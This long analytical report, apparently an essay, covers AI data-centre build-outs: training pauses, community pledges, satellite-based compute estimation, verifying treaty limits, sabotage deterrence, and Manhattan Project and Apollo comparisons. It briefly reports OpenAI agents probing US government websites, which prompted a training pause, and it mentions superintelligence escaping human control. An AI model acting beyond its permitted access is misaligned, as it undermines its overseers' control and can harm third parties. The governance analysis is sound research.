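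OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites.

Developers kept buying capacity throughout this period. In August, OpenAI joined a project in Ohio whose first 800 MW should be available in 2028. Seven weeks after Amodei's essay, a prospectus amendment raised Anthropic's minimum payments to Google by about $10 billion.

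On one reading, a developer can support a pause and keep building capacity without contradiction. A developer that pauses training can use the same chips to serve customers or study safety, and it will need them if it resumes training later. Capacity due in 2028 would not affect a pause this autumn. A company can also sincerely want everyone to slow down while preparing in case no one does.

The other reading is that every new commitment makes stopping more expensive. Anthropic's payments due in the year to September 2027 average $5.8 billion a month. If a pause idled the two-thirds of its compute that does not serve customers, Anthropic would waste about $3.9 billion a month. That would rise to about $6.4 billion a month from late 2027, when average payments increase.

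The right reading depends largely on customer demand. During a shortage, Anthropic could sell most of the idle capacity, so a short pause would cost it little. In a slump it could not sell that capacity, and it would be under the most pressure to release a better model when its payments were hardest to meet. Even in a shortage, a long pause would be costly, because customers might leave for newer models elsewhere. According to thezvi, Anthropic claims in its prospectus that it will lose to rivals unless its AI systems help build their successors.

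A promise to slow down if everyone else does reveals little about a developer's intentions, because a developer with no wish to slow down could make the same promise and lose nothing unless the others agreed. Pausing without waiting for rivals is stronger evidence that a developer wants to slow down, since it loses training time whatever they do. Giving up capacity, for instance by using a 90-day exit clause, would be stronger still, because the developer might not be able to get the capacity back.

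### OpenAI's undertakings to host communities

On 5 November 2026, two days after voters elected many critics of data centres, OpenAI published a National Community Compact. The company promised to pay the full cost of its electricity and the infrastructure its campuses need, use less power at peak times, publish water and electricity use for each site, and largely stop asking public officials to sign non-disclosure agreements. *OpenAI promises greater transparency in data centre deals after backlash* (Bass, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had planned the announcement before the election results.

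OpenAI had good reason to seek local support. About three-quarters of voters in an ABC News poll opposed new data centres in their communities, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Pledges To Pay Its Own Power Bills, Drop NDAs For Data* (2026). Local opposition disrupted at least 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said some of the company's projects might be delayed.

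Electricity costs little compared with such a delay. A site with 1 GW of IT power would use at most about $680 million of electricity a year at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. The site's chips would earn about $1.8 billion a month at the rents IREN charges on five-year contracts. If the promise brings a site into use one month sooner, the extra revenue could pay for more than two years of electricity. This makes the promise believable, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would accept conditions that seriously slowed construction.

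The compact also covers fewer sites than residents might expect. It applies only to future campuses that OpenAI owns and operates, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI pledges to pay electricity, infrastructure costs for future AI data centres*. Oracle or SoftBank will own the hardware at all seven US Stargate sites that Epoch described in April, so the compact probably covers none of them. Residents near the Stargate site in Saline, Michigan, who have complained about its effects on the grid and water supply, would have to rely on other agreements.

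Big technology companies, including OpenAI, signed a White House pledge in May to cover the cost of building new data centres, but it was not legally binding (Shapero, *OpenAI rebrands data centers as ‘compute campuses,’ unveils new framework*). OpenAI now wants governments to turn similar commitments into law. Such laws would protect residents better than a voluntary promise and would also impose the same costs on OpenAI's rivals.

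In Fearon's terms, OpenAI ties its hands by promising annual public reports, because residents and journalists can compare them with the compact. It has also promised financial assurances before major spending begins, to protect other electricity customers if it delays, shrinks or cancels a project. The protection depends on the amount assured. If a utility spends $1 billion on upgrades for a campus that OpenAI then cancels, and the assurance covers only $300 million, other customers could have to pay the remaining $700 million.

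## What outsiders can observe

A satellite can photograph a data centre's roof and the equipment around it, but not the chips inside. Epoch AI therefore measures the cooling equipment. Almost all the electricity that chips use ends up as heat, so a site with more cooling can run more chips.

### From cooling fans to power, chips and cost

To find a site, Epoch starts with news reports, company announcements and other databases, then looks for the exact location in permits and satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch searched images of the county and found a large area of newly cleared land. The buildings there matched those at an Amazon site it already knew in Indiana. Cooling units outside the building, rows of backup generators and a substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory.

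Epoch counts a data centre's cooling units and measures their size and fans. It then estimates how much heat each unit can remove, using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which is about 212 MW by the industry's usual conversion.

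Two formulas turn cooling capacity into power:

IT power = cooling capacity ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of facility power to IT power at full capacity. Epoch assumes 1.2 for companies like Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence. The overhead is between 1 and the peak PUE, so the Omaha site could support 175 to 210 MW of IT power.

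The number of chips follows from IT power:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × 1.74)

When Epoch knows how many chips a data centre has, it uses that number to estimate IT power, which it considers more reliable than estimating the number of chips from the power. Crusoe has disclosed that each building at Abilene holds 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. At about 1.2 kW each, the chips need about 60 MW. Multiplying by 1.74 to cover the rest of the server, networking and storage gives about 104 MW of IT power, close to Epoch's figure of 103 MW.

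If the chip type is unknown, Epoch assumes the site contains the chips its owner was buying a quarter earlier. A wrong guess can distort the compute estimate more than an error in power, since Abilene has about 1.6 times as much compute per megawatt as New Carlisle and 2.6 times as much as Horinger. Epoch estimates cost by multiplying IT power by its standard figure of $38 billion per gigawatt.

Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. The model's results have fallen between 77% and 118% of figures from other sources, but this comparison favours the model because Epoch adjusted it using some of the same figures. Misidentified equipment can cause larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers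 and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Outsiders can use permits and company statements to check estimates of a site's power. For Abilene, Epoch had six estimates of facility power per building, from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. Air-quality permits list the backup generators, whose total capacity often matches the site's peak power. Generator capacity is becoming a less reliable guide, because many of the largest AI sites now install much less backup.

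### The Abilene correction

In early April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that four buildings at Abilene were operating, with 0.6 GW of facility power. A post by Oracle then implied that only 200 MW of IT power, or about 0.3 GW of facility power, was in operation on 22 April. Epoch halved its estimate to two buildings and pushed back its estimated opening dates for the next two from 1 April to late May, and for the last two from July to November, according to its *Changelog*.

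Epoch was about right on how much power each building could use, but it wrongly assumed that buildings that looked finished were working. This overstated the site's compute by about 255,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate was off by a factor of two, while Epoch expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 in 80% of cases. That margin probably applies better to what a site can eventually run than to what it is running today.

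Corrections can also be incomplete. Epoch AI changed the headline figure in its article on Stargate the next day, but the article still described four of the eight buildings as operational.

Epoch made another correction that month, about what was inside the buildings at Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio. It had included five data centres and a large tent. An industry expert said that the five data centres were not the ones Meta had fitted with 129,000 H100 chips, and that the tent was not for AI. Epoch removed them, which cut the site's projected compute from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents.

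### What images show and what they miss

| Question | Evidence from images | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Has construction started? | Clear, even in free low-resolution images | Building permits |
| How much power could the site use? | Usually a good estimate, from the cooling | Air-quality permits, utility statements |
| Which chips does it hold? | None | Company statements, chip sales |
| Is it working? | Weak | Company statements, drone video |
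| Who owns and uses it? | At most a familiar building design | Contracts, company filings |
| How many staff does it have? | Parked cars | Job adverts, company filings |

Images are most useful when they contradict a claim about construction. On 21 April 2025, the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its 100 MW data centre in Ajman were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and that the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but it also moved its target from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026, and that target covered only an initial phase.

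Local people can use images too. In April 2025, aerial photographs of Colossus 1 in Memphis showed 35 gas turbines, although the company's permits covered only 15. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and an image from October showed 12.

Once a building is finished, its outside changes little, so ordinary images reveal much less. Heat images might help. SatVu, which sells them, told DataCentreNews UK that they show activity as it happens, by day or night. If that is right, they could prevent a mistake like the one at Abilene, but a warm building could be training a model or serving customers. Power readings can help identify training, according to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), but an outsider would need access to them.

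Even the best public database is far from complete. In December 2026, Epoch estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Some of the missing sites may be small rather than secret. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute.

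### Warning times

The first building at Abilene gives a rough guide to how much warning each stage offers:

| Stage | Time until the building worked |
|---|---|
| Land clearing begins | 16 months |
| Shell is complete | About 9 months |
| Cooling is complete | At least 3 months |
| Chips begin to arrive (not visible from above) | About 3 months |

Outsiders get less warning when a developer reuses an existing building, because there is no land to clear or shell to build. At Colossus 1, they had under four months.

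Outsiders get more warning of very large sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power. The one-year figure was SpaceXAI's projection for Colossus 2, but Epoch's later estimates imply that the site took 14 to 16 months.

Epoch also predicted in November 2025 when five sites would reach 1 GW, and every date was too early:

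| Site | Predicted month in 2026 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January | March |
| Colossus 2 | February | Between April and June |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March (borderline) | About 0.83 GW at the end of November |
| Prometheus | May | About 0.88 GW at the end of November |
| Abilene | July | Between September and November |

The figures for Fairwater Atlanta and Prometheus assume that facility power is 1.3 times IT power. The Prometheus comparison is a little unfair, because Epoch later removed buildings from its data on that site. Still, a rival that relied on these forecasts would have had more time than it expected.

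Outsiders would have far less time to notice if a developer put existing chips to a new use. If OpenAI had switched all the chips that served customers to training or research at the end of 2025, it would have gained about 870,000 H100-equivalents, or 85% of what the Abilene data centre took 29 months to provide. A developer that already controls the chips could probably switch them in days, because it would mainly be changing software. The switch could take longer if the chips are rented. SpaceXAI, for example, would have to give Anthropic 90 days' notice before taking back the capacity it rents to Anthropic for its own use.

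There are limits to how far a developer can switch chips from serving customers to training. Chips at scattered sites can't easily work together on one training run, and customers would notice if their service became slow or expensive. For a large commercial developer, customer complaints might therefore give an earlier warning than satellite images.

### Could a large project stay unnoticed?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines whether states could enforce an international agreement that limits AI development. It concludes that outsiders can find most sites above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody tries to hide them. Smaller sites are much harder to detect.

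Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can't rule out that a state is hiding a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide. A site with 100,000 actual H100s would draw about 130 MW, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). One building at Abilene has slightly more compute than 100,000 H100s, and Colossus 2 has about 15 times as much.

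Koopmanschap and Barten base the 10 MW limit on a single open-source study and acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. The limit also depends on power and cooling, so more compute fits below it as chips improve. At Abilene's density, 10 MW of IT power supports about 12,000 H100-equivalents, and that number would double in about two years on the trend described earlier.

Sales records give a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden site. Epoch traced the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips in its data (probably counted as H100-equivalents). Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. A hidden site could hardly hold more chips than that, and the missing chips are more likely to be spread among many small owners.

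The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes forecasts and scenarios, estimated that before a treaty took effect, China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the US unambiguous evidence. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, a post about the group's scenario *AI 2040*, quotes the estimate. In the scenario, which the group recommends rather than predicts, the US and China act to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task, until 2040.

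That estimate assumes that China starts a year before the deal and carries out the diversion well, and that the US is equally competent at the scenario's countermeasures. The range would be about 20,000 to 280,000 H100-equivalents if applied to the roughly 20 million that existed at the end of 2025. Because the scenario assumes much more compute by the time of the deal, its median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, roughly the size of Colossus 2 today. That figure doesn't allow for the chance that the US discovers the project later.

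Images are only one way to find such a project. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also lists suppliers' records, public information such as social media posts, and inspections of suspicious sites. Whistleblowers and spies could add more. Public estimates can't include much of this, since intelligence agencies don't publish what they can do. The Institute for Progress recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without other countries' cooperation, which suggests it considers their present methods inadequate.

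Even if outsiders found every chip, they would not know what its owner will do with it. The researcher Tom Davidson criticises the plan in *AI 2040* for adding "dry tinder", a large stock of declared compute that developers could quickly redirect to AI research if the treaty collapsed.

### Would rivals sabotage a bid for dominance?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states already watch each other's AI projects closely enough to deter a bid for dominance. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who led Scale AI at the time.

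Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. They argue that superintelligence could give one state overwhelming power over its rivals, or escape human control and endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore rather stop a project to build it than let the project succeed. They could begin with espionage, move on to cyberattacks, and physically attack data centres as a last resort. A state that expects this response has less reason to start such a project.

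If rivals can sabotage data centres, a state that concentrates its compute in one enormous site gives them a clear target and a year or more to prepare. There is some evidence that they can. *America's Superintelligence Project* reports that US data centres rely on key components made in China, many of which could be compromised. This does not show that a rival would take the risk.

The main difficulty is telling a project aimed at dominance from ordinary commercial capacity. Both need the same chips, cooling and power, and a company may serve customers and train its most advanced models at the same site. Satellite images also could not have shown that Claude led a growing share of Anthropic's research in 2026.

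Suppose that one of 100 large sites is part of a bid for dominance, and that a warning sign has a 90% chance of flagging that site and a 10% chance of flagging each of the others. On average, it would flag 0.9 dangerous sites and 9.9 ordinary ones, so a flagged site would have only about an 8% chance of being dangerous. A rival that attacked flagged sites would usually hit a commercial data centre.

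Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that states can learn more than what is visible from outside. Spies can learn what a project is for, and the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, which would help them avoid sabotaging ordinary services. They compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory. In the example, if inspectors wrongly flagged only 0.1% of ordinary sites, a flagged site would have about a 90% chance of being dangerous.

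*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that states could probably verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years, given a serious effort. States would have to agree on inspections, and one scheme would also require special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides trust. Until such a scheme exists, deterrence depends on spies, whose reports may be wrong, or may arrive too late if a developer switches existing chips to a new purpose.

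Sabotage might also delay a project only briefly. The five largest sites together hold about 4.9 million H100-equivalents, roughly a fifth of what Nvidia is expected to ship in 2026, so a state that lost one site could move its work elsewhere. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think sabotaging a project is relatively easy, and a rival could attack more than once. But each attack would increase the risk of war, especially if the target turned out to be commercial.

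To reduce that risk, they recommend that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, and build data centres far from cities. New data centres could follow this advice, but the largest now operating is in Memphis.

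## The Manhattan Project and Apollo

People who call for a state-led AI programme often point to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or to Apollo, which put the first people on the Moon. Both acquired sites, equipment and staff very quickly. Five tests help to decide whether a past programme is a useful comparison for an AI build-up:

| Test | Why it matters | AI build-ups |
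|---|---|---|
| Was the goal a single achievement or a continuing service? | A programme with a single goal can stop buying once it succeeds | A service, with new models and chips every few years |
| How fast did the assets lose value? | Equipment that ages quickly is expensive to buy early | Chips fast, buildings slowly |
| Who paid? | A programme that taxpayers fund doesn't need customers | Customers, lenders, shareholders and suppliers |
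| Could rivals watch? | A builder that can see its rivals' progress can judge what speed is worth | Rivals can see the sites, but not what the chips are doing |
| Did the needed staff already exist? | Training can take longer than construction | Some did, but few people have run very large clusters |

### Backing several methods in 1942

An atomic bomb needs material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Uranium-235 can do this, but it makes up only 0.72% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. Plutonium can too, but it has to be made in a nuclear reactor. At the start of 1942, nobody had produced a useful amount of either.

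The US Department of Energy's official history (2010) describes four methods of producing fissile material that the project's scientific committee considered. Gaseous diffusion pumps uranium gas through a very fine membrane, centrifuges spin it, and electromagnetic separation bends beams of uranium with magnets. The fourth method was to make plutonium in reactors. The committee could not tell which method was most promising, so on 23 May 1942 it recommended building pilot plants for all four and planning full production.

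James Conant, one of the project's scientific leaders, counted five methods, probably because he treated two kinds of reactor separately. He thought all five looked equally promising, but unforeseen delays could make some six months or a year slower than others. Dropping any of them might therefore mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously" (quoted in Lenfle, 2011, *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*).

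This argument holds even if every method is certain to work eventually. Suppose each method's delay is equally likely to be anything from zero to 12 months. A single method will be six months late on average. The fastest of two will be four months late, the fastest of three will be three months late, and the fastest of four will be 2.4 months late. Each extra method saves less time than the one before. Lenfle notes that RAND researchers later found little benefit in going beyond three or four.

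On 12 November 1942, the project's governing committee cancelled the centrifuge method, whose parts kept failing, and moved the other three methods to full-size plants without building pilot plants first. This went further than Nelson's later advice to compare cheap prototypes before paying for a full system.

Expert reviewers then nearly dropped electromagnetic separation, which the project turned out to need. They ranked gaseous diffusion first and wanted only a small electromagnetic plant. According to the Y-12 National Security Complex, which now occupies the plant's site, Conant won a compromise on a plant that could produce 100 grams a day. Gaseous diffusion still had no reliable membrane well into 1944, and the electromagnetic plant did the final enrichment for the Hiroshima bomb.

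The Manhattan Project pursued several methods of producing fissile material in parallel, but the government committed the money in steps. The Department of Energy's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb* concludes that no single decision created the project. Work on the electromagnetic method received $400,000 in December 1941. The proposed budget for 1943 was roughly $90 million, and on 28 December 1942 President Roosevelt approved a programme that itemised $500 million in costs. The final cost was about $2.2 billion.

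The project did not always wait for one of these steps to succeed before starting the next, though. On 1 December 1942, General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who ran the project, told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building reactors. Scientists in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction the next day.

### Building before the processes worked

Groves's predecessor had put off buying the main site, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, to study it further. Groves acted to secure its 59,000 acres within two days of taking over in September 1942. The plants followed just as quickly:

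| Plant | Method | Work began | Production began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y-12, Oak Ridge | Electromagnetic separation | February 1943 | Early 1944 |
| K-25, Oak Ridge | Gaseous diffusion | June 1943 | January 1945 |
| S-50, Oak Ridge | Thermal diffusion | Second half of 1944 | Early 1945 |
| Hanford, Washington State | Reactors and chemical separation | 1943 | Around the end of 1944 |

Builders broke ground at Y-12 a month before engineers settled its design. In September 1943, builders started K-25's main building without a working membrane.

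*The New World* (Hewlett and Anderson, 1962) lists the project's monthly spending in a table that a reader copied beneath Wellerstein (2013), *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* Monthly spending peaked at $111 million in August 1944. By the end of that year the project had spent $1.3 billion, 68% of its total through 1945, and K-25 had not yet produced anything.

Skipping pilot plants caused trouble at Y-12. Magnets shorted out, welds failed and vacuum tanks leaked, and Groves shut down the first production line in December 1943. Y-12 National Security Complex's *Operations start and shipments begin* gives the plant's formal start date as 27 January 1944, but its first four lines did not all run together until April, four months late. A pilot plant might have exposed these faults earlier, but building one would also have taken time, so it's unclear whether skipping it saved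 time overall.

The Manhattan Project built an intermediate plutonium reactor at Oak Ridge while the full-size ones were under construction at Hanford. In April 1944, scientists found that the Oak Ridge reactor's first plutonium split spontaneously five times as often as earlier samples. This ruled out the simpler "gun" bomb design for plutonium. If they had waited for Hanford's plutonium, they would have learned this more than half a year later.

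Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, had kept a small team working on a harder design called implosion. In July 1944 he reorganised the laboratory around it within two weeks. He also kept the gun design open as an option in case the measurements were wrong, asking that for the next month the laboratory be able to return to it with no more than a month's delay.

### Using the uranium plants in series

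By spring 1944, neither Y-12 nor K-25 could produce enough enriched uranium alone. Oppenheimer suggested adding thermal diffusion, which separates uranium using the temperature difference between a hot and a cold surface. The project's leaders had passed over this method, and the Navy was developing it independently. The Navy's process enriched uranium only slightly, but that was enough to improve the material going into Y-12.

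If thermal diffusion raises the share of uranium-235 from 0.72% to 0.9%, each kilogram that enters the next plant contains 25% more uranium-235, so the same machines can produce up to 25% more enriched uranium.

Groves gave a contractor 90 days to bring the S-50 plant into operation. This deadline was possible partly because S-50 consisted of 21 copies of the Navy's plant and could use steam from K-25's nearly finished power station. That station had a capacity of 238 MW (Department of Energy, 2013). By April 1945, uranium was passing from S-50 to K-25 and then to Y-12.

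Lenfle argues that earlier writers on parallel projects missed the possibility of combining methods because they assumed that a manager tries several and picks one. Groves and Oppenheimer did combine methods, and they also added a new one and moved staff from one method to another. Combining the uranium methods was easy because each plant took in uranium and sent out the same material at a higher enrichment.

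Lenfle describes the uranium methods as competitors until the crisis of mid-1944, but according to the Department of Energy's official history, Groves decided in late summer 1943 to use K-25's output in Y-12. If so, the combination was partly planned, and managers elsewhere could look for ways to combine methods from the start instead of waiting for a crisis.

The project could have had its first bomb at about the same time with either material. It tested a plutonium bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August. Groves could not have known this in 1942, and the military expected to need more than one bomb, so pursuing the second material increased output as well as protecting against failure of the first. The plutonium programme did need its own backup design, because the gun design failed.

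Other urgent weapons programmes did not necessarily work this way. Lenfle and two colleagues found that Polaris, the US Navy's submarine missile programme, concentrated on controlling the design process. In another paper, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020), Lenfle and a co-author complain that project managers now insist on phased control even for very uncertain projects. Phased control is still sensible when a builder knows the method, as with most data halls.

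### Recruiting and training half a million people

The Manhattan Project grew from almost nothing in August 1942 to a peak of 125,310 workers in June 1944. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people in total had worked on it by August 1945, nearly four for each job at the peak. Turnover among Oak Ridge's construction workers averaged 17% a month, enough for half of a crew to leave in less than four months.

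The Manhattan District, the Army organisation that ran the project, recorded its recruitment methods in an internal history. The District obtained scientists mainly through contracts with universities and companies, skilled builders through trade unions, and plant operators through travelling recruiters and the US Employment Service. It also relied on wartime powers. Job applicants had to consider the project's vacancies first, some employers lent it electricians for 90 days, and the government made others release machinists.

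Only scientists and engineers had operated the first electromagnetic machines, and the company that ran Y-12 couldn't hire enough of them. The company began to recruit young women straight from high school and trained many of them on pilot machines at the site, according to Y-12 National Security Complex's *Both construction and operations continue to increase*. Tennessee Encyclopedia's *Calutron Girls* describes recruitment across the Southeast for a plant with 1,152 machines. Almost 5,000 operating and maintenance staff were in training or at work before the first line started, and Y-12 needed nearly 22,000 workers by spring 1945.

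The trainers explained each step in simple terms that the recruits could remember. In *Bob Ellingson remembers*, from the Y-12 National Security Complex, a former employee recalls a contest in which the young women outperformed scientists from Berkeley. The story is one person's memory of a friendly competition, but the plant's output shows that people without degrees could do the job.

### Apollo's flights and building sites

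In May 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a person on the Moon by the end of the decade. By then, American astronauts had made one flight, which lasted 15 minutes.

NASA, the US space agency, gained experience in stages. The Mercury programme made six one-person flights between 1961 and 1963, and showed that a person could work in orbit. The Gemini programme made ten two-person flights in 1965 and 1966. Its crews stayed in space for up to two weeks, worked outside the spacecraft, and practised meeting and docking with another craft.

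NASA developed Apollo's hardware while these flights were going on. In July 1962 it chose a plan that required two spacecraft to meet in orbit around the Moon, although no American crew had yet met another craft in any orbit. A Gemini crew first did so in Earth orbit in December 1965. If meeting in orbit had proved too difficult, NASA would have had to redesign Apollo when spending on it was already at its peak.

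Between August and October 1961, NASA announced a huge new launch area in Florida, a rocket factory in New Orleans, a control centre in Houston and a test site in Mississippi, all before it approved the design of the Saturn V rocket in January 1962. The Florida site had room for Nova, an even larger rocket that NASA never built. Land was cheap compared with rockets, so the extra space kept that option open at little cost.

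Groves built several complete systems to find out which was best, but NASA compared three routes to the Moon on paper and chose one, because engineers could calculate the fuel and weight each needed. NASA duplicated work only on parts that were hard to predict. From 1963 it paid two companies to develop rival engines for the lunar lander's descent, and picked one in 1965. When the engine for leaving the Moon burned unevenly, NASA hired another company to design a new fuel injector and fitted it to the original engine. Lenfle found the same kind of combination at Oak Ridge.

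### Testing all the stages at once

The Saturn V had three stages, which fired one after another. Wernher von Braun's rocket team planned to fly the first stage with dummy upper stages, then add working ones on later flights. In November 1963, George Mueller, NASA's new head of human spaceflight, ordered "all-up" testing instead, with working versions of every stage on the first flight.

Suppose each of the rocket's three stages has an 80% chance of working the first time. If NASA adds one working stage per flight, it can't test the whole rocket until the third flight, even if nothing goes wrong. With all-up testing, there is a 51% chance that the whole rocket works on the first flight (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). But a failure in the first stage destroys the other two before they can be tested. Extensive test-firing of the stages on the ground reduced this risk.

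The first Saturn V flew successfully in November 1967. The second, in April 1968, lost two engines and failed to restart another. NASA still put astronauts on the third, which took them around the Moon that December. Von Braun later wrote that the landing could not have happened as early as 1969 without all-up testing. His judgement is somewhat more credible because his team had planned to test the stages gradually.

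Apollo moved fast but still made basic mistakes. In January 1967, a fire in a cabin filled with pure oxygen and flammable materials killed three astronauts during a rehearsal on the launch pad. No American crew flew for almost 21 months afterwards.

### The rise and fall of Apollo

Apollo cost about $25 billion. NASA's total spending, which also covered other programmes, rose from under $1 billion in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966, about 4.4% of all federal spending. Its workforce, including contractors, grew from about 47,000 in 1960 to 411,000 in 1965. Both began to fall years before the first landing in July 1969. By 1970 the workforce had dropped by more than half, and by 1974 yearly spending was about $3.3 billion.

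NASA stopped ordering new Saturn V rockets in 1968, before any had carried a crew. It landed crews on the Moon six times, the last in December 1972, and cancelled three more planned landings.

### Applying the five tests

| Test | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A first bomb, then a continuing supply | A landing, which NASA repeated five times |
| Loss of value | Very fast for most of Y-12; slow for K-25, which ran for decades | Each rocket flew once, but the launch site served later programmes |
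| Who paid | The US government | The US government |
| Could rivals watch? | Germany saw little, but Soviet spies learned a great deal | Yes, since NASA worked largely in public |
| Did the staff exist? | Builders and chemical engineers did; plant operators did not | Missile engineers did, but in far smaller numbers than NASA needed |

Y-12 shows how quickly a better method can make equipment obsolete. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Y-12 Plant* reports that all but one group of the plant's machines shut down a year after the war. By then K-25 could enrich uranium more cheaply. The Army could accept this loss because the machines had already served their purpose. An AI developer with a five-year lease still has to pay the rest of it if it replaces its chips after a year.

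Both programmes also spent extra money on speed partly because they overestimated a rival. American leaders feared that Germany would get the bomb first, but in late 1944 Allied investigators found that its project was far behind. The Soviet government didn't approve a crewed Moon landing until 1964, three years after Kennedy's speech. AI developers can avoid part of this mistake by checking satellite images of each other's sites. They have much less evidence about rivals' models and research, so they could still overspend on speed.

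### Lessons that carry over

The Manhattan Project supports paying for several methods at once when delay would do serious harm. An AI developer could do this for power, for example by ordering gas turbines while it waits for a grid connection. Apollo shows that the developer needn't pay for several options when engineers can choose between them by analysis alone.

Both programmes also support the earlier conclusion that a builder should commit early to land and power. K-25's power station was useful to S-50 before K-25 could run, and NASA's launch site outlasted the rocket it was built for. General-purpose sites keep their value when the equipment changes, but chips, like Y-12's machines, can become obsolete.

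A small working version can be worth building even when time is short. Oak Ridge's intermediate reactor revealed the plutonium problem while Hanford was under construction, and Gemini tested docking while contractors built Apollo. An AI developer can complete one hall, with its power, cooling and chips, and run real work on it before fitting out the rest. Like all-up testing, this exposes faults in how the parts work together, but it puts only one hall at risk. Operators for the other halls can also train there.

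Lenfle's idea of combining methods applies only partly to AI developers. A developer can train a model on one supplier's chips and serve customers on another's, so a chip that performs poorly at one job may still be useful for the other. But a developer can't make up for a shortage of power with more chips.

### Lessons that fail

Neither programme needed revenue. The atomic bomb cost a little under 1% of what the US spent on the Second World War, according to Wellerstein, and Groves could treat the cost of an unused plant as insurance. A company that duplicates its facilities has to find customers for both sets or absorb the loss. It can probably find them during a shortage of compute, but in a slump the duplicates only add to its debt.

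A programme with a single goal can also shrink once it reaches that goal. The Manhattan Project's spending fell by 70% between 1944 and 1946. By contrast, about half of Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments falls due after 2030, and if the company stopped replacing old chips, it would soon lose customers to rivals with better ones.

AI companies also lack Groves's powers over labour. They have to outbid other employers for electricians and engineers, which raises everyone's costs. A government could give AI projects priority, but in peacetime it would have to justify taking workers from housing and factories.

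Lenfle considers powerful central management essential for running methods in parallel, because someone has to see every method and move resources between them. In an AI build-up, the developer, cloud company, landlord and lenders each control part of the project under separate contracts. A developer can move its own researchers as quickly as Oppenheimer did, but it can't order a landlord to give priority to another site.

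James Webb, who ran NASA for most of the 1960s, argued in 1969 that other large national problems could benefit from NASA's approach to management, but the historian John Logsdon concluded that Apollo depended on a rare combination of political circumstances. Congress was already cutting the budget before the first landing, which supports Logsdon's view on funding. Webb's argument is stronger for methods such as all-up testing, which depend on engineering rather than politics. A state that copied Apollo's methods for AI would still need to keep funding the work after its first success, which NASA could not persuade Congress to do.

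## Navies, reactors, chip industries and fibre networks

The US government was the only customer for both the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Many other build-ups, including the four in this section, have had to run for decades or find people to pay for them, which makes them closer to AI in some respects. The German navy before 1914 shows how a rival can misread a building schedule. South Korea's reactors and Taiwan's chip industry show how a country that lacks experienced staff can acquire them. The US fibre networks of the late 1990s show what happens when builders overestimate demand.

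| Test | German navy | Korean reactors | Taiwanese chips | US fibre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A permanent fleet | A continuing power supply | A lasting industry | A continuing service |
| Loss of value | Fast, as ship designs changed | Slow | Fast for machines, slow for skills | Slow for cable, fast for the electronics |
| Who paid | Taxpayers | A state utility and its lenders | The state, then investors and customers | Mostly lenders and shareholders |
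| Could rivals watch? | Hulls, but not contracts | Yes | Factories, but not production methods | Routes, but not how much traffic they carried |
| Did the staff exist? | Mostly | Very few in the country | Few in Taiwan, more abroad | Mostly |

### A fleet fixed by law

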